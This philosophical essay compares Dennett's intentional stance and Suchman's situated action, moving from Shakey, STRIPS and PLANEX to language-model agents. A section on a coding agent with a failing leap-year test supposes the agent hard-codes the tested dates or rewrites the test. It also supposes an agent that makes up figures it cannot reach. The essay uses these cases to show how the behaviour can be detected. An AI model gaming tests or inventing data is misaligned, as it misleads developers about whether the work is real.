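# The Intentional Stance and Situated Action as Ways of Describing Artificial Agents

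## Two questions about what an agent does

The intentional stance and situated action are two ideas about how to describe and explain behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the first in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). To take the intentional stance towards something is to predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman set out the second in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Situated action is her term for action that people work out in particular material and social circumstances, using plans as one resource among others. Dennett wrote about a chess computer, and Suchman about a photocopier with a computerised help system.

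In artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, mice, chess programs and robots are all agents in this sense, whether or not they have minds.

Dennett and Suchman were mostly answering different questions about agents. Dennett asked what entitles an observer to say that an agent believes or wants something. Suchman asked what part plans play in producing what the agent does. The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other. A washing machine runs through a fixed sequence of steps that an engineer wrote, so a plan in the strictest sense produces its behaviour, but crediting it with beliefs does not help anyone predict what it will do. A chess program may compute each move afresh from the position on the board and keep no plan between turns, yet its opponent still does well to treat it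 as wanting to win.

### Describing an agent by its beliefs

People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires. We might say that a woman took her umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Philosophers call this folk psychology, and it extends beyond people. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anybody can tell which way the mouse will go, without knowing about maze experiments, by supposing that it has noticed both and wants the cheese and not the cat. Dennett adds that when such a prediction fails for a person, we first revise our view of what the person knew (he can't have heard, she doesn't speak English) or how much they cared, and doubt their rationality only as a last resort.

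Beliefs and desires are about something. The mouse's belief, if it has one, is about the cheese. Philosophers have called this property intentionality since Franz Brentano revived the term in 1874. Because "intentional" can also mean "on purpose", Dennett spelled the word with a capital letter in 1971 to keep the two senses apart. He also offered a rough linguistic test. In most sentences, one name for a thing can replace another without making a true sentence false. If the night porter has grey hair and is the thief, then the thief has grey hair. In sentences about belief, this substitution can fail. A detective may believe that the night porter locked the safe without believing that the thief locked it, even though they are the same man. Dennett took this failure as a sufficient sign of intentionality and did not attempt the harder task of defining it fully.

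The 1971 paper began the line of essays that led to *The Intentional Stance*. In it Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour an observer can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Something is therefore an intentional system only in relation to someone's attempt to predict it. The opponent of a chess computer can work from its physics, from its program, or from the assumption that it will choose the best move it can find, and Dennett thought that only the last was manageable for the best machines of the day. An opponent who makes that assumption needs no opinion about what the machine is made of or whether it is conscious. Dennett was careful to add that his definition made no claim that such systems *really have* beliefs. By the time of the book he held the stronger view that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the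 strategy reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. Much of the philosophical dispute over the stance is about this stronger view.

### Suchman's book and its subject

Suchman's book grew out of a commercial problem. According to *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* (Duguid, 2012), Xerox kept adding functions to its copiers to stay ahead of competitors, and customers found the machines increasingly hard to use. More detailed instructions threatened to overwhelm them, so the company tried an "expert help system", a program that would derive a plan from the user's goal and guide the user through it. Suchman, one of the first social scientists at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), studied people using a copier with this kind of system. The study became her Berkeley anthropology dissertation in 1984, a PARC report in February 1985,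 and a book in 1987. For the second edition in 2007, she left the original text almost unchanged but added new chapters and footnotes, partly to answer people who she thought had misread it.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, treated plans as ways of talking about action, and objected to the idea that a plan sits in the actor's head and directs behaviour. A plan stated in advance has to be vague, because it must leave room for circumstances that nobody can foresee. When people describe the plan afterwards, they leave out the improvising, which makes the action look as though it had followed the plan all along. None of this implies that people do without plans. Duguid reads Suchman as asking what people do with a plan once they have one, and this reading fits the text. He complains that prominent theorists of artificial intelligence have repeatedly taken her to be proposing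 that situated action replace planning.

Situated action is also a narrower idea than situated cognition, a family of views holding that thinking depends on its setting. That family includes Jean Lave's work on apprenticeship and Edwin Hutchins's work on ship navigation.

Suchman saw one point where description and production meet. Observers can read indefinitely many intentions into the same behaviour, and a person can express the same intention in indefinitely many ways. Suppose nobody can tell a device's behaviour from that of an intelligent actor. If only behaviour counts, the device is intelligent. If the process behind the behaviour counts too, we have to say how the device's process must resemble ours. If two processes are the same whenever they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, behaviour is again the only test. Under any other criterion, no behavioural test can settle whether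 the device is intelligent. Suchman judged the puzzle "somewhat moot" because engineers were having such trouble building a device that even appeared purposeful. The limits of machines in 1985 gave her a reason to postpone the puzzle but didn't solve it.

### The planning model

Suchman argued against the planning model, the view that purposeful action is the execution of a plan worked out beforehand from a goal and a description of the world. The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram gave this view its classic form in 1960 in *Plans and the Structure of Human Behavior*, a reply to behaviourism. They defined a plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order in which it performs a sequence of operations, and they compared it to a computer program. "Hierarchical" means that steps contain smaller steps. Making tea, for example, includes filling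 the kettle, which includes turning on the tap. A plan also needs information to work on. In the book's first chapter, "Images and Plans", they argued that a human being builds up an internal model of the universe, called the Image, and that the effect of an event on behaviour depends on how the organism represents it there.

Suchman opened her report by comparing two navigators, an example she took from the anthropologist Gerald Berreman. The European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it throughout the voyage. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with an objective but no course. He steers by wind, waves, current and stars, and he can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his route. Suchman thought cognitive scientists had based their account of action on the European navigator,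 partly because his chart makes his actions easy to explain. Her thesis was that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, whether or not anyone planned it, so even the European with his chart must respond to the conditions he meets at sea.

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had by then turned the European navigator into software. From 1966 to 1972, according to *Shakey the Robot*, they worked on a mobile robot of that name with a limited ability to perceive and model its surroundings. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described the planning program that they were building for their robot research. It works with three kinds of thing:

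- A *state*, or world model, is a set of logical statements, such as "the robot is in room R1".
- A *goal* is a statement that the plan must make true.
- An *operator* describes an action. It has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, and two lists of effects: statements to delete from the world model and statements to add to it.

If the preconditions of an operator follow from a state S, applying the operator gives a new state, S′ = (S − delete list) ∪ add list. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal is true. Anything an operator does not mention stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to deal with the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, the programmer had to write special axioms for such facts, such as that a box stays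 put while the robot moves around. The convention greatly reduces computation, but it also assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, as the SRI group knew. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described existing work as confined to single robots with single goals in static environments, and discussed how to relax those limits.

### A robot, a box and a shut door

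*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces a scenario that includes an errand in which a robot in room R1 must fetch a box from room R2. Door D1 joins the two rooms, and two other doors connect them through a third room, R3. Three operators are enough for this errand. The preconditions below are the ones Fikes gave. The deletions follow the pattern of two similar operators that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote out in full in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*.

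| Operator | Preconditions | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go into R2 | An open door connects R2 with the robot's room | Robot is in R1 | Robot is in R2 |
| Go to the box | Robot and box are in the same room | Robot is next to something else | Robot is next to the box |
| Push the box into R1 | Box is pushable; robot is next to it; an open door connects R1 with the robot's room | Robot is in R2; box is in R2 | Robot is in R1; box is in R1 |

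The planner works backwards from the goal, "the box is in R1". This does not follow from the world model, so the planner searches for an operator that would add it and finds the push. Pushing requires the robot to be next to the box, which "go to the box" would add. Going to the box requires the robot to be in R2, which "go into R2" would add. This last operator requires an open door between R1 and R2, and the world model already contains the statement that D1 is open, so the plan is complete. The robot will go into R2, go to the box, and push the box into R1.

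So far the robot has not moved. Nilsson and Fikes warned readers not to confuse operators, which change statements in the world model during planning, with the corresponding routines, which turn the wheels. When the first routine runs, the robot arrives at D1 and the door is shut, contrary to the world model. The routine corrects the model, but the plan doesn't cover this case, since its first step has failed and the other two depend on that step succeeding.

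Fikes had written a second program, PLANEX1, for such occasions. For each point in the plan, it keeps a minimal set of statements that must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. After every action, it checks these sets backwards from the end of the plan and runs the step that belongs to the first set it can prove. It therefore skips steps whose work is already done and repeats steps that failed. With D1 shut, it can prove none of the sets, so it calls the planner again, and the planner returns a detour of five steps: go into R3, go into R2, go to the box, push it into R3, push it into R1. Fikes presented this as an anticipated scenario and did not report a run of the physical robot.

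Engineers therefore knew that plans go wrong well before Suchman's book, and had a program for replanning some sixteen years earlier. The more interesting limitation is that such a program can handle only the surprises it has the vocabulary to describe. In Fikes's scenario, the robot bumps into a box missing from its world model, backs off, takes a picture and adds a description of the box, which it can do because the system already has a vocabulary for boxes. But the operators that Fikes and colleagues used to illustrate planning in 1972 have no vocabulary for shut doors. Going through a door requires only that the robot be in one room and that the door connect it with the other, and both remain true when the door is shut. A supervising program like PLANEX1 would therefore find the conditions for that step still satisfied and send the robot at the door again.

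A programmer can repair this by adding a statement about open and shut doors, as in the 1971 version. That statement still doesn't cover a door that is ajar, blocked by a chair, or held closed by somebody who wants privacy. A person on the same errand would push, knock, or call out. One can hold that more statements and operators would handle these cases, or agree with Suchman that no list written beforehand can substitute for what a person does on meeting the door.

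### Agents built on language models

Today's language-model agents are built differently. A language model is a program, trained on very large quantities of writing, that takes in text and produces a continuation. By itself it only outputs text, so to make an agent, a developer puts the model inside an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a prompt containing the task, instructions and descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search or a command that opens a file. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for one of the tools. If the output is a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a step limit. The recorded sequence of steps is called the agent's trajectory.

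Suppose the errand is to fetch some figures from a colleague's folder, and the folder is locked. The agent can respond to this even if the developer never wrote an operator with "the folder is open" among its preconditions. The error message is added to the prompt, and the next output depends on it. The agent may look for a copy elsewhere, ask for access, or make the figures up. Many developers have the model write a plan first, but in the basic loop that plan is more text in the same prompt. PLANEX1 could act only on steps that the planner had supplied, whereas the model in this loop does not have to follow its plan line by line, and the plan may not influence the later steps at all.

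Dennett's question also changes with language-model agents. An opponent had to infer a chess computer's goals from its moves, but a language-model agent can print "I want to check the file before I answer". That sentence is another output of the model, so an observer who wants to use it to predict the agent's behavior still has to find out whether the agent then checks the file.

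## How the intentional stance predicts behaviour

According to Dennett, a chess player can predict a computer's next move from the physical stance, the design stance or the intentional stance. The stances differ in how much the player has to assume about the machine.

The physical stance needs the fewest assumptions. The player works from the actual state of the machine and the laws of nature, and traces the electricity from the keys through the circuits to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but nobody could do it in practice, because the state of too many parts matters. People mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when it has broken down and the cause is obvious, as when nobody has plugged it in. They can predict a malfunction only from this stance, since in the other two they assume there won't be one.

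From the design stance, the player ignores the physical details and assumes that the machine and its parts work as the designers meant them to. Someone who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions by hand. The player can do this at several levels of detail, treating the parts as routines that generate strategies, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but nobody can tell from the dial what it will do when pumped full of liquid helium. Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks. They can also be too laborious to make, and Dennett believed that the best chess programs of 1971 had already become too complex for their own designers to follow.

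A player who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer works as designed and that its design is good. The player works out the best move, given the computer's goals, the rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. That information can include facts about the player. For example, if the computer has a record of the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, its best move may be one that invites an exchange.

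This extra assumption gives predictions more ways to fail. A flaw in the program can make the computer play a bad move even though nothing has broken. The player may not know what information the computer has, several moves may be equally good, or the player may be too weak to find the best move. An amateur facing a modern chess engine has this last problem at nearly every turn and can predict little about its moves, but can quite safely predict that the engine will win.

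Dennett regarded the choice of stance as a practical matter. He wrote that one can refuse to take the intentional stance towards a chess computer and "accept its checkmates". The same person can switch between stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Suppose a program keeps losing its queen in long games. Its opponent sets traps for the queen, its redesigner looks for the routine that sets the queen's value too low, and its repairman checks whether the processor overheats after an hour.

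### From beliefs and desires to a prediction

Guessing the best move is fairly easy in chess because the rules fix the goal and both sides can see the board. For people and animals the observer has to supply more. Dennett gave a procedure that covers them too:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
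3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do it.

Predictions made this way depend on what the agent ought to believe and want, so Dennett added more specific rules. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute all the truths that bear on the agent's interests and that its experience so far has made available. We would assume that a man who sat awake in a room while a friend loaded a gun knows about the bullets. But he probably has no belief about the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in that room, because he had no reason to count them, although he could have. Dennett admitted that the rule leads us to attribute slightly too much, because people forget things, even important ones.

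An agent can have information stored within reach without being able to use it. In his 1971 paper, Dennett gives the example of a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. The sheikh possesses the information in it in one sense, but nobody could use that fact to predict what he will do. The chess computer has to possess its information in a stronger sense, one that already resembles belief.

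The rule also leaves out false beliefs. To attribute one, an observer needs what Dennett called a special genealogy, an account of how the false belief arose. Suppose a man in a bar believes that there is a snake on the next stool. The error began with a hallucination, but his belief also rests on true ones: that he seems to see a snake, that he is sitting in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. Someone who believes a lie typically has true beliefs about who told it and how clever that person is. Dennett guessed that fewer than ten per cent of a person's beliefs would fall outside the rule, though he very much doubted that anybody could count beliefs. Without the requirement for a genealogy, an observer could explain away any failed prediction by inventing a false belief.

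The observer attributes desires in much the same way, starting with basic ones such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adding whatever the agent believes to be good for it or to be the best means to something else it wants. Attributing a harmful or bizarre desire requires a special explanation, as attributing a false belief does. Some desires are too specific to attribute without language. Nobody could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to someone who hadn't asked for them. But people often have to ask for something more specific than what would have satisfied them. Dennett imagined a customer who orders baked beans and is asked "How many?" What an agent asks for is therefore strong evidence of what it wants, but not a perfect guide.

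The observer also has to decide how rational the agent is. Dennett advised assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downward as the evidence requires. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never holds contradictory beliefs. Infinitely many things follow from any belief, but the observer only needs to assume that the agent reaches the few conclusions that matter to its present situation.

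Dennett explained in 1971 why predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires requires an assumption of rationality. If we think a driver believes the bridge ahead has collapsed and wants to stay alive, we can predict that she will brake only if we also assume that she will act sensibly on both. If she might equally well do something stupid, attributing the belief to her doesn't help us predict what she will do. It also makes sense to start by assuming perfect rationality, because an agent can fall short of it in countless ways, and "somewhat irrational" yields no definite prediction until the observer knows which of them applies. Once a chess program has shown that it never looks more than four moves ahead, for example, its opponent can revise the assumption to include that limit and set a trap five moves deep.

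The intentional stance predicts behaviour well in broad outline but poorly in detail. A chess player typically has very many legal moves, but Dennett reckoned that perhaps half a dozen have any merit. An observer who can't tell which move the player will make can still rule out most of them. Similarly, nobody can use the stance to predict a stock trader's exact orders or the exact words of a politician's speech, but someone who knows these people may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions.

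Dennett saw this coarseness as a strength, because it lets an observer chain predictions together without knowing how each step will happen. If the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid Soviet agent, we could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet, the secretary would lose his duties pending investigations, newspapers would print editorials, and readers would write letters about those editorials. No practical extension of physics or biology would let anyone predict that sequence.

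### A coding agent and a failing test

The same steps apply to a language-model agent that writes software. In an invented example, a program has a function that counts the days between two dates. A test, which is a small program that checks the function, runs it on 28 February and 1 March 2024. The function returns 1, but the right answer is 2 because 2024 was a leap year, so the test fails. A developer tells the agent, "Make the failing test pass."

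In principle, one could use the physical stance to predict the agent's edits from the electrical state of the computers that run it. In practice, this stance is useful for predicting the effects of breakdowns. For example, if the power fails while the agent is saving a file, the file may be incomplete.

The design stance is much more useful, at least for the program that runs the loop. The developer knows that this program gives the model three tools, which read files, edit files and run tests, and that it stops after fifty steps. She can predict that the agent will not send an email or take a fifty-first step. She can also change the design so that the program blocks any edit to a test file, and predict that every such edit will fail. But she can't predict in this way what the agent will write in the function. That depends on the language model, which chooses an edit using billions of numbers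 set by training, not written instructions that she could follow. Even if she assumes that every multiplication of those numbers will be correct, she has no manageable way to work out the edit from them.

To take the intentional stance, she begins with the beliefs the agent ought to have. These include what the test expects, what the function returned, and the contents of any file the agent has opened. They probably also include the rule for leap years, which appears often in the text used to train language models. They do not include the contents of unopened files, even those in the same folder. So if a billing program in an unopened file depends on the wrong answer, she should not expect the agent to allow for it.

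The desires are harder. The agent's purpose could be to fix the bug, or it could be to make the test report success. The developer's words fit the second goal better, though she almost certainly wants the first. Each goal gives its own predictions:

| Situation | If the goal is to fix the bug | If the goal is to make the test report success |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is easy to find | The agent adds the missing leap-year rule | The agent probably adds the rule too, since that is quick |
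| The fault is very hard to find | The agent keeps looking, or reports that it could not find the fault | The agent makes the function return 2 for these two dates, or changes the test to expect 1 |
| The test is wrong and expects 3 | The agent leaves the function's answer correct and reports the mistake in the test | The agent makes the function return 3 |

When the fault is easy to find, both goals lead to the same edit, so a passing test gives no evidence about which goal to attribute to the agent. The developer can learn more by trying the function on dates that the test doesn't cover. There are also 2 days from 28 February to 1 March 2028, so a function with the leap-year rule returns 2, while one with a special case for 2024 still returns 1.

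If the agent changes the test to expect 1, its goal may be to make the test pass. Or its goal may be to fix the bug, and it may falsely believe that the test is wrong. Dennett's rule requires a history of how this false belief arose, which might involve an old comment in the code that the function should ignore leap days. The developer can delete the comment, restore the files and run the agent again, several times if necessary, because language models often produce different output from the same prompt. If the agent now repairs the function, the false belief was the better explanation. Nobody can restart a person like this, so in this one respect an attribution is easier to check for a software agent than for a human.

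The developer still cannot predict the exact code, just as with the trader's exact orders. There are many ways to write a leap-year rule, and the developer has no reason to expect one rather than another.

### Predictable mistakes

A third explanation of the edit is that the agent had the right goal and all the right information but made a mistake. People constantly make such mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a 1981 essay, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) argued that Dennett's account could not accommodate them because it defines an intentional system as perfectly rational, which people are not. Suppose an astronaut sends his craft into a spin because he got a sum wrong when working out a control setting by hand, or because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense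 if having beliefs means believing everything that follows from them.

Stich also denied Dennett's claim that we doubt a person's rationality only as a last resort. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change. Stich first assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

Stich found two lines of defence in Dennett's writings. On what he called the hard line, common sense does fail when people are irrational, and we stop attributing beliefs to them and turn to the design stance. Dennett's example was an asylum attendant handling a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what anyone suggests. Stich thought this was right only for errors we can't imagine making ourselves. He compared two factory employees. Oscar fails to halt a dangerous operation because nobody has yet proved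 the theorem that would have shown him the danger, and everyone accepts this as an excuse. Otto has memorised the rule that a red light means evacuation, but he sees the red light, does nothing, and says that evacuating never occurred to him. We can't accept this, so we look for a hidden motive. Both men failed to draw a conclusion that followed from what they believed, but only Otto's failure makes us doubt the description of him.

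Dennett also argued from evolution that we should expect agents to be rational. If we found strange creatures on another planet and had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them, Dennett wrote, we could assume that they respond suitably to the common dangers and benefits of their surroundings, and attribute beliefs and desires to them on that basis. Stich answered that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food that looks similar will have many false beliefs about poison, but may do very well if other food is plentiful. Selection can also favour a bad rule of inference that happens to give good results in the usual environment. I think this reply refutes any general claim that evolved creatures reason correctly. It is weaker against Dennett's example, because an observer who knows that the animal overreacts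 to bad food can still predict what it will refuse to eat.

On the soft line, the observer attributes a limited rationality that fits the agent. Dennett had considered formalising this as the set of inferences an agent uses to get from its beliefs to further beliefs. A perfectly rational agent's set would contain every valid inference. Any real agent's set contains fewer, but it can't be empty, or an observer who knew one of the agent's beliefs could infer nothing about the rest. Dennett doubted there was any principled way to choose a set in between. He compared choosing one to adding a rule to chess that makes a game legal as long as it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

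Dennett's comparison with chess proves less than he wanted. A chess teacher who knows that a beginner keeps leaving his king in check can predict an illegal move without making it legal, and an observer can likewise predict a bad inference without approving of it. Dennett admitted that we predict lapses, such as a player forgetting about a knight once his opponent moves the queen. But he regarded these predictions as loose generalisations that we could make rigorous only by restating them from the design or physical stance. That seems to me mostly a question of where to draw the boundary between the stances, since "he will forget the knight" still describes the player by what he knows and fails to keep in mind.

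Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied to Stich with both defences. We can understand someone who seems irrational as falling slightly short of rationality, or as rational by a different standard. The boy at the lemonade stand nearly does the sum correctly. Alternatively, he may be sensible to estimate quickly and accept an occasional error when customers are waiting.

Each half of the reply has a weakness. Treating errors as slight departures works when they are rare and scattered. When people keep repeating the same error, an observer who expects roughly rational behaviour will be wrong every time, and anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict better. Changing the standard avoids this only if the observer fixes the new standard in advance. If we choose it after seeing what the boy did, we can call any behaviour rational and we predict nothing.

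So Stich's strongest claim, that the method leaves us unable to describe mistakes at all, is wrong. Dennett always allowed the observer to revise downward from perfect rationality, and a revised description can include the astronaut's bad arithmetic. But Stich was right that in everyday practice, when an error is familiar, we don't rule out every other explanation before doubting someone's reasoning. He was also right that we can't infer which errors to expect from the assumption of rationality. We learn this by watching how people, or one particular person, go wrong.

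Stich thought that we mostly decide what someone believes by imagining ourselves in their position and asking what we would say, which is why we can easily make sense of ordinary human errors. If he is right, this habit is risky with a coding agent, because its errors may not resemble ours. A developer would do better to read the trajectories of the agent's earlier runs and see where it tends to go wrong.

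I find Stich's objection hardest to answer where it concerns the word "ought". He asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. He doubted that such questions had a clear meaning, let alone that one theory could answer them all. The difficulty hardly arises in chess, because the rules define winning, but it does arise for the agent with the failing test. The agent's instruction names one goal while the developer has another in mind, and Dennett's rule for desires does not settle which of them the agent ought to have.

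## Whether beliefs attributed from outside are real

Dennett did not accept that beliefs and goals exist only in an observer's description, though a case where a coding agent's behaviour fits two goals and no rule settles which it ought to have might suggest otherwise. His stronger view is that being a believer consists only in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. This view covers particular beliefs too. For example, a system believes that the boiler is on if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of the system.

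Dennett thought that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by using the intentional stance and can confirm it only by checking how well the predictions turn out. His view falls between two familiar opinions. Some people think having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside the person that observers can only guess at until somebody looks. Dennett agreed with them that belief is objective. Others think it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends on what the person asking cares about.

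Many readers have taken Dennett to mean that beliefs are useful fictions. He admitted that he had sometimes invited a similar reading, on which something could be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. He corrected this by saying that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance towards something, but not whether the resulting predictions come true.

### Lecterns, Martians and thermostats

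The thesis still looks too permissive, because it is hard to see what it would exclude. Dennett thought that the stance works, at least a little, on clams, apple trees and even lightning. An electrician explained to him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a more obvious path. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay where it is, as the lectern does.

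Dennett answered that the lectern doesn't qualify as a believer because treating it as one gives us no new predictions. We already knew it would not move, and we chose the beliefs to fit. But someone playing against a chess computer could predict almost nothing about its play without attributing beliefs and goals to it.

This answer creates a new difficulty, because an engineer who understands a thermostat also loses nothing by giving up talk of its beliefs, while someone with no mechanical knowledge may find such talk useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an extreme version, in which Martians understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict everything we do from the motions of particles, without mentioning beliefs. It seems to follow that from their point of view we are not believers.

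Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a regularity in the world they are observing. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They could do this without seeing that the market would have carried on in just the same way if he had dialled with another finger or used other words, or if a different broker had placed the order. The possible ways of ordering 500 shares have little in common physically, but in all of them the broker is trying to do the same thing.

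He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop on the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

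The Martian could also find the regularity by running the physics again with a different finger or a different route home and seeing that the outcome stays the same. This method is longer, but we should expect it to work if the regularity was there to find. Dennett himself pointed out that the story is flawed, because a Martian who bets against a human is already treating the human as an opponent with beliefs. He concluded that the Martians might fail to recognise us as intentional systems, but that they could not lack the idea altogether, because beings who theorise and communicate must apply it to themselves.

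Dennett used a thermostat to ask what a system's beliefs are about. We might credit a simple thermostat with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but nothing in its mechanism is specific to heat. With other attachments, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, we can attribute to it only a state meaning that something is too low and that it should switch something else on. Only its present attachments connect that state to a room and a boiler.

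Dennett then imagined adding to the device. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do. A mechanism that recognises shivering and compares fuel prices would be no good for controlling a train. If someone moved it to a new setting, its senses would register the difference and its internal states would change. Eventually we can't imagine another setting in which it would work, and at that point, Dennett thought, we say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

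In Dennett's view, no single addition turns a thermostat into a believer, and the additions never rule out, in principle, every alternative interpretation of what its states are about. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemistry, which nobody can detect in daily life. Someone switched overnight with her double would not notice, just as the simple thermostat would not register a move to a water tank, but fooling the person requires a duplicate of the whole planet.

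The enriched thermostat example also addresses the suspicion that predictability is a shallow test that almost any machinery could pass. The test is shallow for ordinary thermostats, but Dennett argued that it severely limits what can be going on inside a system that behaves sensibly in many different situations.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say exactly what the Martians would miss. He compared beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part of a boat, but any good explanation of why boats capsize includes it. A precise definition is not enough to make a point useful in this way. Dennett's "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity but is of no use to any science.

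He explained the difference with an image made of printed dots. It has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row runs ten black, then ten white, and so on, forming five black squares. Describing the image dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot, while stating the rule takes far fewer. If the printer gets some dots wrong at random, a sender who wants to transmit the exact image has to add a list of the errors. The pattern is then worth using only if the rule and the list together take fewer than 900 bits.

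Dennett made this comparison in words. The information theorist Claude Shannon's formula supplies the numbers. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the shortest list of errors takes on average 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

| Dots wrong | Expected number of errors | Bits needed to list them | Bits saved, before stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
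| 1% | 9 | about 73 | about 827 |
| 10% | 90 | about 420 | about 480 |
| 25% | 225 | about 730 | about 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | none |

The list of errors saves bits only if it is coded efficiently. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so naming each of 90 wrong dots separately would take about 900 bits, as many as sending every dot. Recording the gap between one error and the next takes fewer. Most gaps are short, and a good code for them averages fewer than five bits per error, or about 420 bits in total. At 50 per cent noise, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so the receiver learns nothing from the rule and no pattern is left. Dennett's noisiest image came from the same program as the others, but he did not want to say that it contained the pattern in hidden form.

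Dennett's criterion, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Naming an image "F" and sending the single letter doesn't count, because a general system needs a name for every possible 900-dot image, and those names would themselves be 900 bits long. The criterion also doesn't depend on what human eyes can pick out. If we convert the noisy squares into a string of letters and digits, they look random to us, but their description can still be shortened by the same amount.

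Dennett discussed belief using the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. Certain groups of cells, such as the five-cell "glider", travel across the grid, and in principle someone could assemble enough of them into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict this computer by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realises that it plays chess can instead ask what White's best move is. This avoids nearly all of the calculation, but the prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray gliders wreck the machine. Dennett thought we make the same trade-off when we predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him.

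The comparison with dots is a loose one here. Someone who predicts a person's behaviour tolerates errors rather than listing the exceptions needed to reconstruct every movement. Dennett allowed for this, saying that we sometimes want an exact copy and sometimes only the part of the pattern that matters to us. But compression then measures only whether some regularity exists. A gas also has a short description in terms of its pressure, yet it has no beliefs. A pattern is one of belief when its short description is about what a rational agent would do.

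A pattern in behaviour may or may not match a pattern in the brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that folk psychology succeeds because the brain contains sentence-like structures, one for each belief, which we detect imperfectly from noisy behaviour. Dennett thought this might be true, but that the success of folk psychology did not prove it. To illustrate, he scattered dots most densely around five vertical lines, then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and set all three to the majority colour. This produced squares with sharp edges, though no step in the process specified edges. He suggested that beliefs may likewise seem so definite because people state them in separate words.

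### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett made his noise with a computer's pseudo-random number generator, which, he noted, has a short description of its own. Someone with the generator's program and starting number could reproduce the noise exactly, so what counts as noise depends partly on which description one uses.

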